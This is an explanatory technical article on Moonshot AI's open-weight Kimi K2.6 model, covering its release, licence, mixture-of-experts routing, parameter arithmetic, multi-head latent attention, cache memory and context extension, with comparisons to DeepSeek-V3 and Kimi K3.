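# Kimi K2.6: architecture, training and technical documentation

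## The April 2026 release and the documents that describe it

Kimi K2.6 is a large AI model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026 and let anyone download its parameters, the numbers set during training. K2.6 takes in text, images and video and produces text. Moonshot promoted it mainly for programming and for long tasks in which the model takes hundreds or thousands of steps without a person guiding each one.

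Moonshot described K2.6 in a blog post and a model card, the page that accompanies the download. Neither explains how the company trained the model, and the card covers the architecture mostly in a single table. For the rest, readers have to consult the reports on two earlier models, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2, and judge how much of them still applies.

### Basic vocabulary

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. A patch-sized piece of an image can also be a token. K2.6 has a fixed vocabulary of 163,840 tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

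The model computes those probabilities by doing a lot of arithmetic on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers learned in training. K2.6 has about a trillion of them. Anyone who has the parameters and the code for multiplying and adding them in the right order has the working model.

A model's architecture is the way its arithmetic is arranged. Like most language models, K2.6 is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. It has 61 of them. Each token enters the stack as a list of 7,168 numbers, and every layer updates the list in two steps. First, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network processes each token by itself. Two models with the same architecture can still behave very differently, because the architecture only determines how many parameters there are and where they go, while training determines their values.

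Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs trillions of tokens through the model, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. After pre-training, the model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make it a better one. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how its attempts score.

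An agent is a model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a browser or a command line, and receives each result as more tokens before making its next call. An agent repairing a large program may make thousands of calls.

### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI announced the model in a blog post, *Kimi K2.6*, and offered it through the Kimi website, the Kimi app, an API (which lets other programs call the model) and Kimi Code, its programming assistant. It also published the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported that users could get the model free or by paid subscription, and put Moonshot's valuation at $18 billion and its annual recurring revenue at over $100 million.

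Sources disagree about the release date. The research firm SemiAnalysis, working from Moonshot's own channels, gives 20 April, and the benchmark files in a copy of Moonshot's Hugging Face repository carry the same date. Lv (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.6, Pushing Boundaries in Coding, Multi-Agent Capabilities*, dates the launch to 21 April. *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), a page by the chip maker NVIDIA, gives 29 April for the Hugging Face release, but that is the day NVIDIA put the model on its own site. The Hugging Face release must have been earlier, because the data-labelling vendor Kili Technology (2026) was already discussing Moonshot's model card as of 22 April.

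The blog post opens with examples of long programming runs. In one, K2.6 installed a small language model on a Mac and used Zig, an uncommon programming language, to rewrite the program that runs the model. This took over 12 hours and more than 4,000 tool calls, and raised the small model's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second. In another, 13-hour run, K2.6 changed more than 4,000 lines of exchange-core, an open-source engine that matches financial trades, nearly tripling one measure of its throughput and more than doubling another. Moonshot chose these examples, so they are evidence that K2.6 can get such results, but not of how often it does.

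The post then covers interface design, "agent swarms" of up to 300 sub-agents, and agents that run in the background around the clock. Moonshot's engineers had one of these agents handle monitoring and incident response for five days. The post ends with a long benchmark table, and by Moonshot's figures K2.6 performed close to the leading closed models of that spring. The post does not describe how the model was trained, and it gives no data sources, token counts or post-training recipe.

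Moonshot AI's model card has the same title as the post, *Kimi K2.6*. It repeats the benchmark table and adds information for running the model, mostly sample code and recommended settings. K2.6 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and an instant mode without that step. Another option, off by default, keeps the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation available to the model. The card also contains the specification table, reproduced here in full with a plain explanation beside each value.

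| Item | Published value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) | Layers hold many small networks, and each token uses a few |
| Total parameters | 1T | About one trillion stored numbers |
| Activated parameters | 32B | Parameters used to process one token |
| Number of layers (dense layer included) | 61 | Height of the stack |
| Number of dense layers | 1 | Layers with one ordinary network and no experts |
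| Attention hidden dimension | 7168 | Length of the list of numbers that represents a token |
| MoE hidden dimension (per expert) | 2048 | Internal width of each expert |
| Number of attention heads | 64 | Attention operations that run side by side in a layer |
| Number of experts | 384 | Experts available for selection in each MoE layer |
| Selected experts per token | 8 | Experts chosen for each token in each MoE layer |
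| Number of shared experts | 1 | An extra expert that every token uses |
| Vocabulary size | 160K | Number of distinct tokens |
| Context length | 256K | Most tokens the model can take into account at once |
| Attention mechanism | MLA | Multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving form |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | The nonlinear step inside the feed-forward networks |
| Vision encoder | MoonViT | The network that turns images and video frames into vectors |
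| Parameters of vision encoder | 400M | Size of that network |

"K" here means 1,024. The configuration file in the repository has the exact figures: 163,840 tokens in the vocabulary and 262,144 in the context.

### The models before and after K2.6

The K2 line began in July 2025 with Kimi K2, which already had a trillion parameters but handled only text. K2 Thinking added reasoning in November 2025. On 27 January 2026, Moonshot released K2.5, which added images, video and agent swarms. The programmer Simon Willison traced these steps on his blog that day in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), where he quotes Moonshot's statement that it built K2.5 on K2 through "continued pretraining over approximately 15T mixed visual and text tokens". K2.6 followed just under twelve weeks later.

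K2.7 Code came out on 12 June 2026. It has the same architecture as K2.6, and Moonshot describes it as a coding model built on K2.6. According to SemiAnalysis, it has no instant mode and uses about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* reports that it scored 62.0 on Moonshot's in-house programming test, compared with 50.9 for K2.6.

Moonshot AI changed the design with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, a one-million-token context and two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, so readers cannot infer K2.6's internals from K3's. The newest model in the line is K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot produced by training K3 further, as China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported in October. After K3 came out, Moonshot closed K2.5 to newly registered API users but kept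 a separate pricing page for K2.6.

### Which technical report exists

Moonshot has written long technical reports on K2, K2.5 and K3. It appears never to have written one on K2.6.

NVIDIA's page mislabels one of its references as a "Kimi K2.6 Technical Report". The link leads to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which is subtitled "Technical Report of Kimi K2.5" and dates from February, two months before K2.6 was released.

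Moonshot's own publications also suggest that K2.6 has no technical report. The K2.6 card links to a "Tech Blog" but not to a report, while the K3 card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, links to both a blog and a "Full Report". Moonshot published that report as *Kimi K3* (2026) on 27 July, the day it released the K3 weights. In the footnotes to the K2.6 blog post, Moonshot refers readers to the K2.5 technical report for the prompts it used in testing. Kili Technology found no K2.6 report two days after the launch, and none has surfaced since.

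One sentence in the model card connects K2.6 to the older reports: "Kimi-K2.6 has the same architecture as Kimi-K2.5". The configuration file supports this. It lists the model type as "kimi_k25" and the text part as "kimi_k2", so K2.6 loads with the software Moonshot wrote for K2.5.

Technical facts about K2.6 therefore have three different standings.

Moonshot published some of these facts about K2.6 itself: every row of the table above, the values in the configuration file, the benchmark scores, the limit of 300 sub-agents, and the licence.

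Other details, such as how the vision encoder treats video and how Moonshot trained a model to direct a swarm, are inherited from K2.5. Moonshot says the design carries over, and the configuration file provides a check. That the training carries over is only an inference, because an identical architecture doesn't imply identical weights or a common history, and Moonshot doesn't say in the K2.6 post or the model card that it started from K2.5's weights. It very probably did, since twelve weeks is a short time and pre-training a second trillion-parameter model of exactly the same shape would have been a strange use of money. Even so, the K2.5 report can only describe what happened up to K2.5, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed what it did next to get K2.6.

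The remaining facts about K2.6 are inherited from K2 through K2.5. *Kimi K2* (Bai et al., 2025) describes the original text pre-training, which produced the base model that Moonshot later extended with images and video. Moonshot states on the K2.6 model card that K2.6 uses K2 Thinking's methods for storing weights in four bits and alternating reasoning with tool calls, but the details of both methods come from the earlier model.

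### "Open source" and open-weight

Moonshot calls K2.6 open source in the blog post and on the model card. On a separate product page, *Kimi K2.6*, the company says this is because the weights and code are publicly available.

K2.6 is "open source" in a looser sense than programmers are used to. Programmers need source code to rebuild a program and make fundamental changes to it. For a model, the nearest equivalents are the training data and the training procedure, and Moonshot has released neither for K2.6. NVIDIA's page lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". The code that Moonshot supplies with the weights is for loading the model and preparing its inputs. "Open-weight" is more exact, because it means that people can download the parameters, whether or not the data and training code are public.

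Because the weights are open, other organisations can host the model on their own machines and modify it, as Krywko (2026) noted about K3 in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. They can't reproduce it from scratch or inspect what went into it.

Moonshot released K2.6's weights and code under a "Modified MIT License". The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot's only added condition is that a commercial product using the model or a derivative of it must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.6'" in its user interface once the product's monthly revenue exceeds $20 million or its active users number over 100 million a month. Companies that meet this condition don't have to pay a fee or ask for permission.

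K2 and K2.5 came with the same clause, apart from the model's name. Moonshot went further with K3, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if they and their affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot also no longer calls the licence a modified MIT one, and it uses the term "open weight" in its own materials on K3.

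## Mixture of experts: a trillion parameters, 32 billion used per token

K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token because each token skips most of the feed-forward parameters. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward half of each layer is a single network, and every token goes through all of it. In K2.6's 60 mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, Moonshot replaced that network with 384 small experts and one shared expert, and each token goes through only nine of these 385.

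The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts their subjects, and training determines what each one does. The model chooses eight of the 384 experts again for every token in every layer. There are about 11 quadrillion possible combinations, so the words of one sentence can pass through very different sets.

Moonshot AI's K2.6 model card gives the number of experts and how many each token uses, but not how the model selects them. K2.6 inherits its selection method from K2, and Bai and colleagues describe K2's architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The formulas below come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

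### One layer, step by step

After attention, a token reaches the layer's second half as a list of 7,168 numbers, *u*. A small component called the router has its own list of 7,168 learned numbers, *eᵢ*, for each of the 384 experts. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is large when the lists point in similar directions. The router then applies the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

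sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

This gives 384 scores. The router adds a small correction, *bᵢ*, to each one and picks the eight experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. To decide how much each of the eight should count, it goes back to the uncorrected scores and divides each by the sum of all eight, so that the weights add up to one:

gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the eight chosen scores)

A copy of the K2.5 configuration on Hugging Face has this division switched on. The eight experts and the shared expert then each process *u*, and the layer adds everything up:

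output = u + E_shared(u) + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

The first term is the token's own list, so the experts amend what is already there and don't have to rebuild it. The other 376 experts do no arithmetic for this token. (The formula leaves out two details: the model rescales *u* before the experts receive it, and it multiplies the routed part by a fixed constant.)

Each expert is a small network of a type called SwiGLU, which has three matrices. Two of them, W_gate and W_up, each turn the 7,168 numbers into 2,048. The third, W_down, turns 2,048 numbers back into 7,168:

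E(u) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate u) × (W_up u) ]

Here × multiplies the two lists of 2,048 entry by entry, and SiLU(z) is z · sigmoid(z). SiLU is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The first matrix's output therefore determines how much each of the 2,048 entries in the second's output is scaled. Without some nonlinear step like this, a single matrix could replace all three.

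The shared expert has the same shape as the routed experts but bypasses the router. According to *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which tested the balancing method that DeepSeek-V3 uses, shared experts reduce redundancy among the routed ones. If processing every token requires the same knowledge, the shared expert can learn it once, so hundreds of routed experts don't each have to learn it.

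### Keeping the experts busy

The correction *bᵢ* counters the router's tendency to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets many tokens early in training improves faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it still more. In the extreme case, a few experts process all the tokens and the rest go unused. Uneven loads also waste hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does.

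The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance added to the training objective. It works, but it also interferes with training the model to predict the next token. DeepSeek mostly replaced it with the correction *bᵢ*. After each training step, the software counts the tokens sent to each expert, then lowers *bᵢ* by a fixed amount for overloaded experts and raises it by the same amount for underloaded ones.

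Suppose that seven of a token's eight expert slots are filled and two experts remain candidates for the last. Expert A scores 0.62 and expert B scores 0.60, but B has received too few tokens recently, so it has a correction of 0.05. This raises its score to 0.65, and B is selected. The layer still computes B's weight from 0.60, so the correction affects which expert is selected but not how much its output counts.

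*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports almost identical prediction quality for the two methods in one comparison on small models (a perplexity of 9.599 with the correction and 9.604 with the penalty, where lower is better). The busiest expert had nearly twice the average load with the penalty, but under 3% more than average with the correction. That test used a different scoring function from DeepSeek-V3's sigmoid, though the same paper found the sigmoid less sensitive to imbalance. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

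### Counting the parameters

Moonshot published enough dimensions for anyone to check the headline figures. An expert has three matrices with 7,168 × 2,048 entries each:

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44,040,192

Each expert has about 44 million parameters. With 384 routed experts in each of 60 layers, the routed experts total about 1.015 trillion parameters, and the shared experts add 2.6 billion. A token uses nine experts per layer, or about 23.8 billion expert parameters across the 60 layers (9 × 60 × 44 million).

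The rest of the model is small by comparison. The first layer has a single ordinary network 18,432 numbers wide, according to the K2.5 configuration. The attention matrices have about 101 million parameters per layer. One table of 163,840 × 7,168 numbers turns each input token into a list, and another of the same size turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

| Part | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
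|---|---|---|
| Experts in 60 MoE layers | 1,017.3 | 23.8 |
| Dense layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attention in 61 layers | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Routers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Sum | 1,026.4 | 32.9 |

The K2.6 card has only the rounded figures, 1T and 32B. The finer ones, 1.04 trillion and 32.6 billion, come from Bai and colleagues and describe K2. (K2.6 also has a vision encoder of 0.4 billion parameters, which is too small to matter here.)

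The active-parameter count above is within 1% of Moonshot's. Part of the uncertainty is about which parameters to count as active. The model looks up only one row of the input table per token, so a strict count would exclude that table, giving 31.7 billion. A review of MoE designs, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), warns that counting methods differ between model reports.

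The gap in the total is harder to explain. The parts sum to 1.026 trillion parameters, about 14 billion (1.3%) less than the reported 1.04 trillion. The method should be more accurate than that, judging by A.X K2, an SK Telecom model with 256 experts and the same layer sizes and vocabulary as Kimi K2.6. The same sum gives 688.1 billion parameters for A.X K2, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 688 billion.

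One candidate is an extra layer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which requires another layer at the top of the stack, and the copied K2.5 configuration has a setting for one such layer. An extra MoE layer of K2's size would hold about 17 billion parameters and bring the total to 1.044 trillion, which rounds to 1.04. This is a guess, because Moonshot has published no breakdown and the third party who uploaded the configuration may have changed the setting.

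### What is cheap about it

K2.6 does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense 32-billion-parameter model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so K2.6 needs around 65 billion operations per token, plus attention operations whose number depends on the length of the text. A dense model of K2.6's total size would need about 2 trillion operations per token.

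The 32 billion figure understates how much memory K2.6 needs. The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, so all 384 must be quickly accessible, even though 376 are idle for any one token. K2.6 has to store about 32 times as many parameters as a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token, which takes hundreds of gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

K2.6's speed is somewhere between that of a dense 32-billion-parameter model and a dense trillion-parameter one. A chip has to read each weight from memory before multiplying by it, and when a model generates text, the reading often takes longer than the multiplying. A person running K2.6 alone only waits for the chip to read the nine experts per layer that the current token needs. A company serving many users processes their tokens in a batch, so that each weight can be read once and used for all of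 them. This helps less with K2.6 than with a dense model, because different tokens use different experts. If the router spread tokens evenly and at random, a batch of 32 would use about half of a layer's experts, and a batch of 100 would use about 88%. With the larger batch, the chips would read most of the trillion parameters, but each expert would process only about two tokens.

An even larger batch gets around this. On average an expert receives one token in 48, so the batch needs 48 times as many tokens to keep each expert as busy as the single network in a dense model. Large services have enough traffic for this and enough chips to put only a few experts on each, but every token then has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and back in each of the 60 layers. The model therefore comes closer to the running cost of a 32B model at a large provider with fast networking than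 on a single machine.

### The sparsity experiments

Moonshot chose 384 experts based on experiments on K2 in which it varied sparsity, the number of routed experts divided by the number chosen per token. K2 and K2.6 both have a sparsity of 384/8 = 48.

Bai and colleagues trained small models that each used eight routed experts and one shared expert per token, so the arithmetic per token stayed constant. They varied the total number of experts to give sparsities of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64. For each sparsity, they measured how the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, fell as training computation increased. Models with more experts consistently had a lower loss for the same training computation.

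The savings are easiest to compare at a fixed loss of 1.5:

| Sparsity | Routed experts | Training computation to reach the same loss, relative to sparsity 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 1.69× |
| 16 | 128 | 1.39× |
| 32 | 256 | 1.15× |
| 48 | 384 | 1× |

The first two steps in the table each double the number of experts and cut the required computation by a factor of about 1.2. The step from 32 to 48 saves a little more than expected from that pattern. Moonshot stopped at 48 even though the models with sparsity 64 did better still. Bai and colleagues give no savings figure for those models.

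Moonshot stopped adding experts because each doubling saves less than a fifth of the training computation but nearly doubles the memory needed whenever the model runs. The K2 report says that higher sparsity makes the infrastructure more complex and that 48 balances performance against cost. It doesn't say how Moonshot weighed that complexity, so a reader can't tell why the company chose 48 in particular.

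It's uncertain how well the curve holds at full size. The small models took around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token, K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴, thousands of times more. Moonshot didn't train a second K2 with 256 experts to see whether the 1.15× held up, which would have been expensive. The experiments also measured only prediction loss, so they can't show whether the extra experts help with tasks such as a long programming job.

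None of this is new evidence about K2.6. Moonshot ran the experiments for K2 in 2025, and K2.6 inherited the answer.

### Comparison with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has a sparsity of 32, so the last comparison in the table is also Moonshot's argument for departing from DeepSeek's layout. Moonshot used 50% more experts in total because it expected to reach the same loss with about 13% less training computation.

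| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Dense layers among them | 3 | 1 |
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 32 | 48 |
| Expert grouping | Yes | No |
| Total parameters | 671B | 1.04T |
| Active parameters | 37B | 32.6B |

Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, explained these choices in a post soon after K2's release. Before training K2, the company tried many alternative architectures, but the best only matched DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot saw no point in being different for its own sake, especially as K2 would already combine a new training algorithm with a larger size. It kept DeepSeek's structure and changed only the numbers, requiring that K2 cost no more to train and run than DeepSeek-V3, which was about the most the company thought it could afford.

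The larger model uses 32 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion because Moonshot halved the number of attention heads. A dense layer in either model is 18,432 numbers wide, which equals the combined width of the nine experts a token uses in an MoE layer. A token therefore uses the same number of parameters in both kinds of layer, for a total of 24.2 billion over 61 layers in each model.

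That saving also offset the extra experts. Liu argues that when the model reads a prompt, it handles so many tokens at once that arithmetic is the bottleneck, and the extra experts add no time. When it writes, the bottleneck is reading weights from memory, and 50% more experts means 50% more expert weights to read. In Liu's example, with the experts spread over 128 chips, each chip reads about 2.5 GB more expert weights than with DeepSeek-V3 but about 5 GB less for attention. These are theoretical estimates for one type of chip, and they assume that all communication overlaps with computation. Liu warns against applying them to other hardware.

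The other two changes are smaller. DeepSeek made the first three layers dense. Moonshot had trouble spreading tokens evenly across experts only in the first layer, so it made that layer dense and used experts in all the others.

DeepSeek-V3 divides its experts into groups, and the router can send each token only to experts from some of them. Liu says this helps balance the work when several experts share a chip. Moonshot planned to put fewer experts on each chip and to handle busy ones by copying them or moving them to other chips, so it dropped the groups. This also gives the router more combinations of experts to choose from. Liu says this improves quality but gives no measurement.

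### Kimi K3: 16 of 896

Moonshot increased the number of routed experts from 384 to 896 in Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. Each token uses 16 of these, and the model also has two shared experts. It has 93 layers, one of them dense.

By Moonshot's measure, sparsity rose modestly, from 48 in K2 to 56 in K3. But K3 has about 27 stored parameters for every active one, compared with 32 in K2, because a larger share of its parameters is in attention and shared experts. The number of experts and the compute each one requires changed more.

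K3's routed experts work on a compressed version of the token. The idea comes from NVIDIA's paper *LatentMoE* (2026). Its starting point is that reading expert weights and moving tokens between chips take up much of the time when a model serves users, while arithmetic is often not the bottleneck, as with K2.6 above. If the model first shrinks each token's list of numbers, each expert has fewer weights and each token takes less bandwidth to send. That leaves room for the developer to add more experts and use more of them per token.

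*GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running K3 faster, describes how the layer processes a token. The router scores the 896 experts using the token's full list of 7,168 numbers. A separate matrix compresses that list to 3,584 numbers, which the 16 chosen experts process. The layer then adds up their weighted outputs and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers. The two shared experts use the full list.

The compression halves the size of each routed expert in K3, from about 66 million parameters at full width to about 33 million (3 × 3,584 × 3,072). That is fewer than in a K2.6 expert, even though the K3 expert's internal width is 50% greater. Across all routed experts, the compression reduces the total from about 5.4 trillion parameters to 2.7 trillion.

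There is little outside evidence on this trade. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a similar test on another model, which halved the width and went from activating 8 of 128 experts to 16 of 256. The experts did the same amount of arithmetic, but training slowed down because compressing, expanding and routing all take time. The paper attributes the slowdown to its implementation, so a better-optimised version might avoid it.

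K3's routing changed most in its balancing. K3 still scores experts with a sigmoid and adds a correction before choosing among them, as its configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* shows. The old method moved the correction up or down by a fixed amount after each step, and someone had to choose that amount. If it was too small, the corrections lagged behind the router, and if it was too large, they overshot. Moonshot replaced this method with Quantile Balancing, which calculates the corrections directly.

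*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains the principle. Each token has a cutoff score that an expert must beat to be chosen. For each expert, the software calculates how far the expert's score falls short of the cutoff on each token in the batch. In K3, a perfectly balanced expert would receive 16 of every 896 tokens, or one in 56, so the software sorts the shortfalls and picks the correction that would lift the expert's score above the cutoff for exactly one token in 56.

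A training batch is spread over many chips, so no chip has all the shortfalls, and averaging the chips' separate answers gives only an approximation. According to a summary of the *Kimi K3* report, Moonshot has each chip sort its shortfalls into 1,000 bins and then adds up the counts from all chips, which gives nearly the exact answer with very little communication between chips.

To keep training stable, Moonshot also replaced the experts' SwiGLU activation function with SiTU in K3. SwiGLU multiplies two numbers that can both grow without limit, so it occasionally produces enormous values. In SiTU, the first number levels off at 4 and the second at 25, so their product can never exceed 100. As another safeguard, according to the same summary, K3 rescales the combined output of the routed experts before expanding it.

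Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning it gets equivalent results with about 40% of the computation. That figure also includes the effects of the new attention design, data and training recipe, and Moonshot gives no separate number for the experts.

More experts also mean more traffic between chips. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of hardware layout, network and software settings. On average, communication took up 89% of the running time. That average includes some poor setups, and the fastest combination finished in less than a fifth of the average time, so running time depends heavily on the network. In its *Kimi K3* blog post, Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 chips joined by high-bandwidth links.

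## Attention and the 256K-token context

Attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens, takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. The experts do the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether the text has a hundred tokens or the full 262,144 that K2.6 accepts.

Moonshot AI's model card for K2.6 lists its context length, 64 attention heads and use of multi-head latent attention (MLA). The internal dimensions below come from the K2.5 configuration on Hugging Face and should apply to K2.6 because Moonshot kept the architecture. Moonshot has disclosed information about long-context training only for K2 and K2.5.

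### Queries, keys and values

An attention head turns each token's 7,168 numbers into three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. To process the newest token, the head compares that token's query *q* with the key *kᵢ* of every token so far, including its own:

scoreᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root stops longer lists from producing larger scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

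aᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far)

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

Suppose a program defines a function near the top of a file and calls it 50,000 tokens later. If the query at the call matches the key at the definition, attention gives the definition a large weight and mixes its value into the calling token's list of numbers in a single step.

The 64 heads in each layer do this side by side with different parameters, and one more matrix combines their outputs into 7,168 numbers.

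A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. But the cache grows by the same amount with each token, and the chips have to read all of it to produce the next token.

### MLA step by step

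With K2.6's dimensions, 64 ordinary attention heads would each store a key of 192 numbers and a value of 128. That makes 20,480 numbers per token in each layer. MLA, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores 576 in their place.

It starts by compressing the token. One matrix turns the token's list *h* of 7,168 numbers into a list *c* of 512. Another turns *h* into 64 numbers, which the model then rotates by angles that depend on the token's position in the text:

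c = W_c h

p = rotate(W_p h)

The cache holds only *c* and *p*, and all 64 heads share them. To get its own key and value, each head expands *c* with two matrices of its own and attaches *p* to the key:

key = [W_K c, p]  (128 + 64 numbers)

value = W_V c  (128 numbers)

From there, attention works as described above. The heads are somewhat constrained because all their keys and values come from the same 512 numbers. Training adjusts the compressing and expanding matrices together, so those numbers tend to keep information that helps the model predict the next token.

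Expanding every stored list again for each new token would take a lot of arithmetic. The software can avoid this by rearranging the calculation:

q · (W_K c) = (W_Kᵀ q) · c

The model multiplies the query by the matrix once and compares the result directly with each stored *c*. For the values, it takes a weighted sum of the stored lists and expands only that sum. Bai and colleagues note that the full keys therefore don't all exist in memory while the model runs. This ruled out a common method of keeping attention scores from exploding in training, so Moonshot developed another, QK-Clip.

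The rearrangement is also why MLA handles position separately. If the model rotated the expanded key, a different rotation would come between *q* and W_K for each earlier token, so the software could not multiply the query by one matrix in advance. Because only *p* encodes position, the rearrangement still works for the other 128 numbers of the key.

### How much memory the cache takes

At two bytes per number, the cache for a full window comes to about 18 GB:

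576 numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

70,272 bytes × 262,144 tokens = 18.4 GB

If every head stored its own key and value, the cache for the same window would take 655 GB, about 36 times as much as with MLA. Few developers would build a model of this size that way, and many use a simpler method than MLA, in which each group of heads shares one key and one value. With eight groups and 128 numbers in each key and value, the cache would take about 66 GB, so MLA still saves more than two-thirds.

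*Kimi K3*, a post from SGLang, an open-source program for running models, supports the arithmetic. It lists the cache for K3's MLA layers as 1.125 KB per token per layer, which is exactly 576 two-byte numbers.

A service may need several copies of those 18 GB. Every head uses *c*, so if the service divides the heads among eight chips, each chip has to hold the whole cache unless the software also divides the text. vLLM, another program for running models, has a recipe for running Moonshot AI's K2.6 on NVIDIA's B300 chips that stores each number in the cache in one byte, which cuts the cache for a full window to about 9.2 GB. The recipe can also keep cached text in the computer's main memory and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text.

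### Why K2 has 64 heads

DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, about twice its number of layers, a ratio DeepSeek chose to make better use of memory bandwidth. Moonshot halved the number of heads in K2, which reduced the arithmetic because every head has to compare its query with every earlier token. The change did not affect the size of the cache, because MLA stores 576 numbers per token in each layer however many heads share them.

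Bai and colleagues report that, with 384 experts and 128K tokens of text, doubling K2's heads from 64 to 128 would increase the arithmetic needed to run it by 83%. A rough count gives a similar result. For each earlier token, a head multiplies 192 pairs of numbers to get the score and then adds in a value of 128 numbers. Across 64 heads, 61 layers and 131,072 tokens, this takes about 330 billion operations per new token, five times the 65 billion or so in the rest of the model. Doubling the heads would raise the model's total by about 86%. At K2.6's full window, attention takes at least ten times as much arithmetic as everything else, and still more with the rearranged calculation, because it works on longer lists.

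Moonshot tested how much using fewer attention heads reduces quality by training pairs of small models on equal numbers of tokens. One model in each pair had as many heads as layers, and the other had twice as many. Across four amounts of training computation, from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10²⁰ operations, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot decided that this didn't justify the extra computation, particularly for agents, which often work with long texts.

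That seems a reasonable trade, but the loss is an average over all tokens, and a model can predict many of them from nearby text. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a model could do almost as well on average and still be noticeably worse at finding one fact 200,000 tokens back.

### From 4,096 tokens to 262,144

Moonshot did most of its pre-training on short sequences, which need much less attention computation per token. It trained K2 on 4,096-token sequences until near the end, when it used 60 billion tokens in 32K sequences and extended the window to 128K with a method called YaRN. Moonshot returned to 4,096-token sequences for most of the further training that turned K2 into K2.5. It then extended the window from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens, also with YaRN.

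The difficulty with longer texts comes from the rotation the model uses to encode position. The model treats the 64 position numbers as the coordinates of 32 points and rotates each point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. It does the same to part of the query. When a head multiplies the rotated query and key, the result depends only on the difference between their angles, which reflects how far apart the two tokens are.

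The pairs turn at different speeds. With K2.5's configuration, the fastest completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 224,000. Over a 4,096-token text, the slowest pair turns less than seven degrees. In a much longer text, it reaches angles that never occurred in training, which makes the attention scores unreliable.

Slowing every pair by a factor of 64 would make 262,144 tokens cover the same angles that 4,096 used to, but it would also make neighbouring tokens hard to tell apart, because the fast pairs distinguish them.

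YaRN therefore slows the pairs by different amounts. Pairs that complete more than 32 turns in 4,096 tokens have already passed through every angle many times, so YaRN leaves them roughly as they are. It slows pairs that complete less than one turn by the full factor of 64, and the rest by intermediate amounts. Under the K2.5 settings, nine pairs keep their speed, twelve slow down fully and eleven fall in between. YaRN also makes the attention scores larger, about double for a factor of 64, because softmax would otherwise spread the weight too thinly over so many more tokens.

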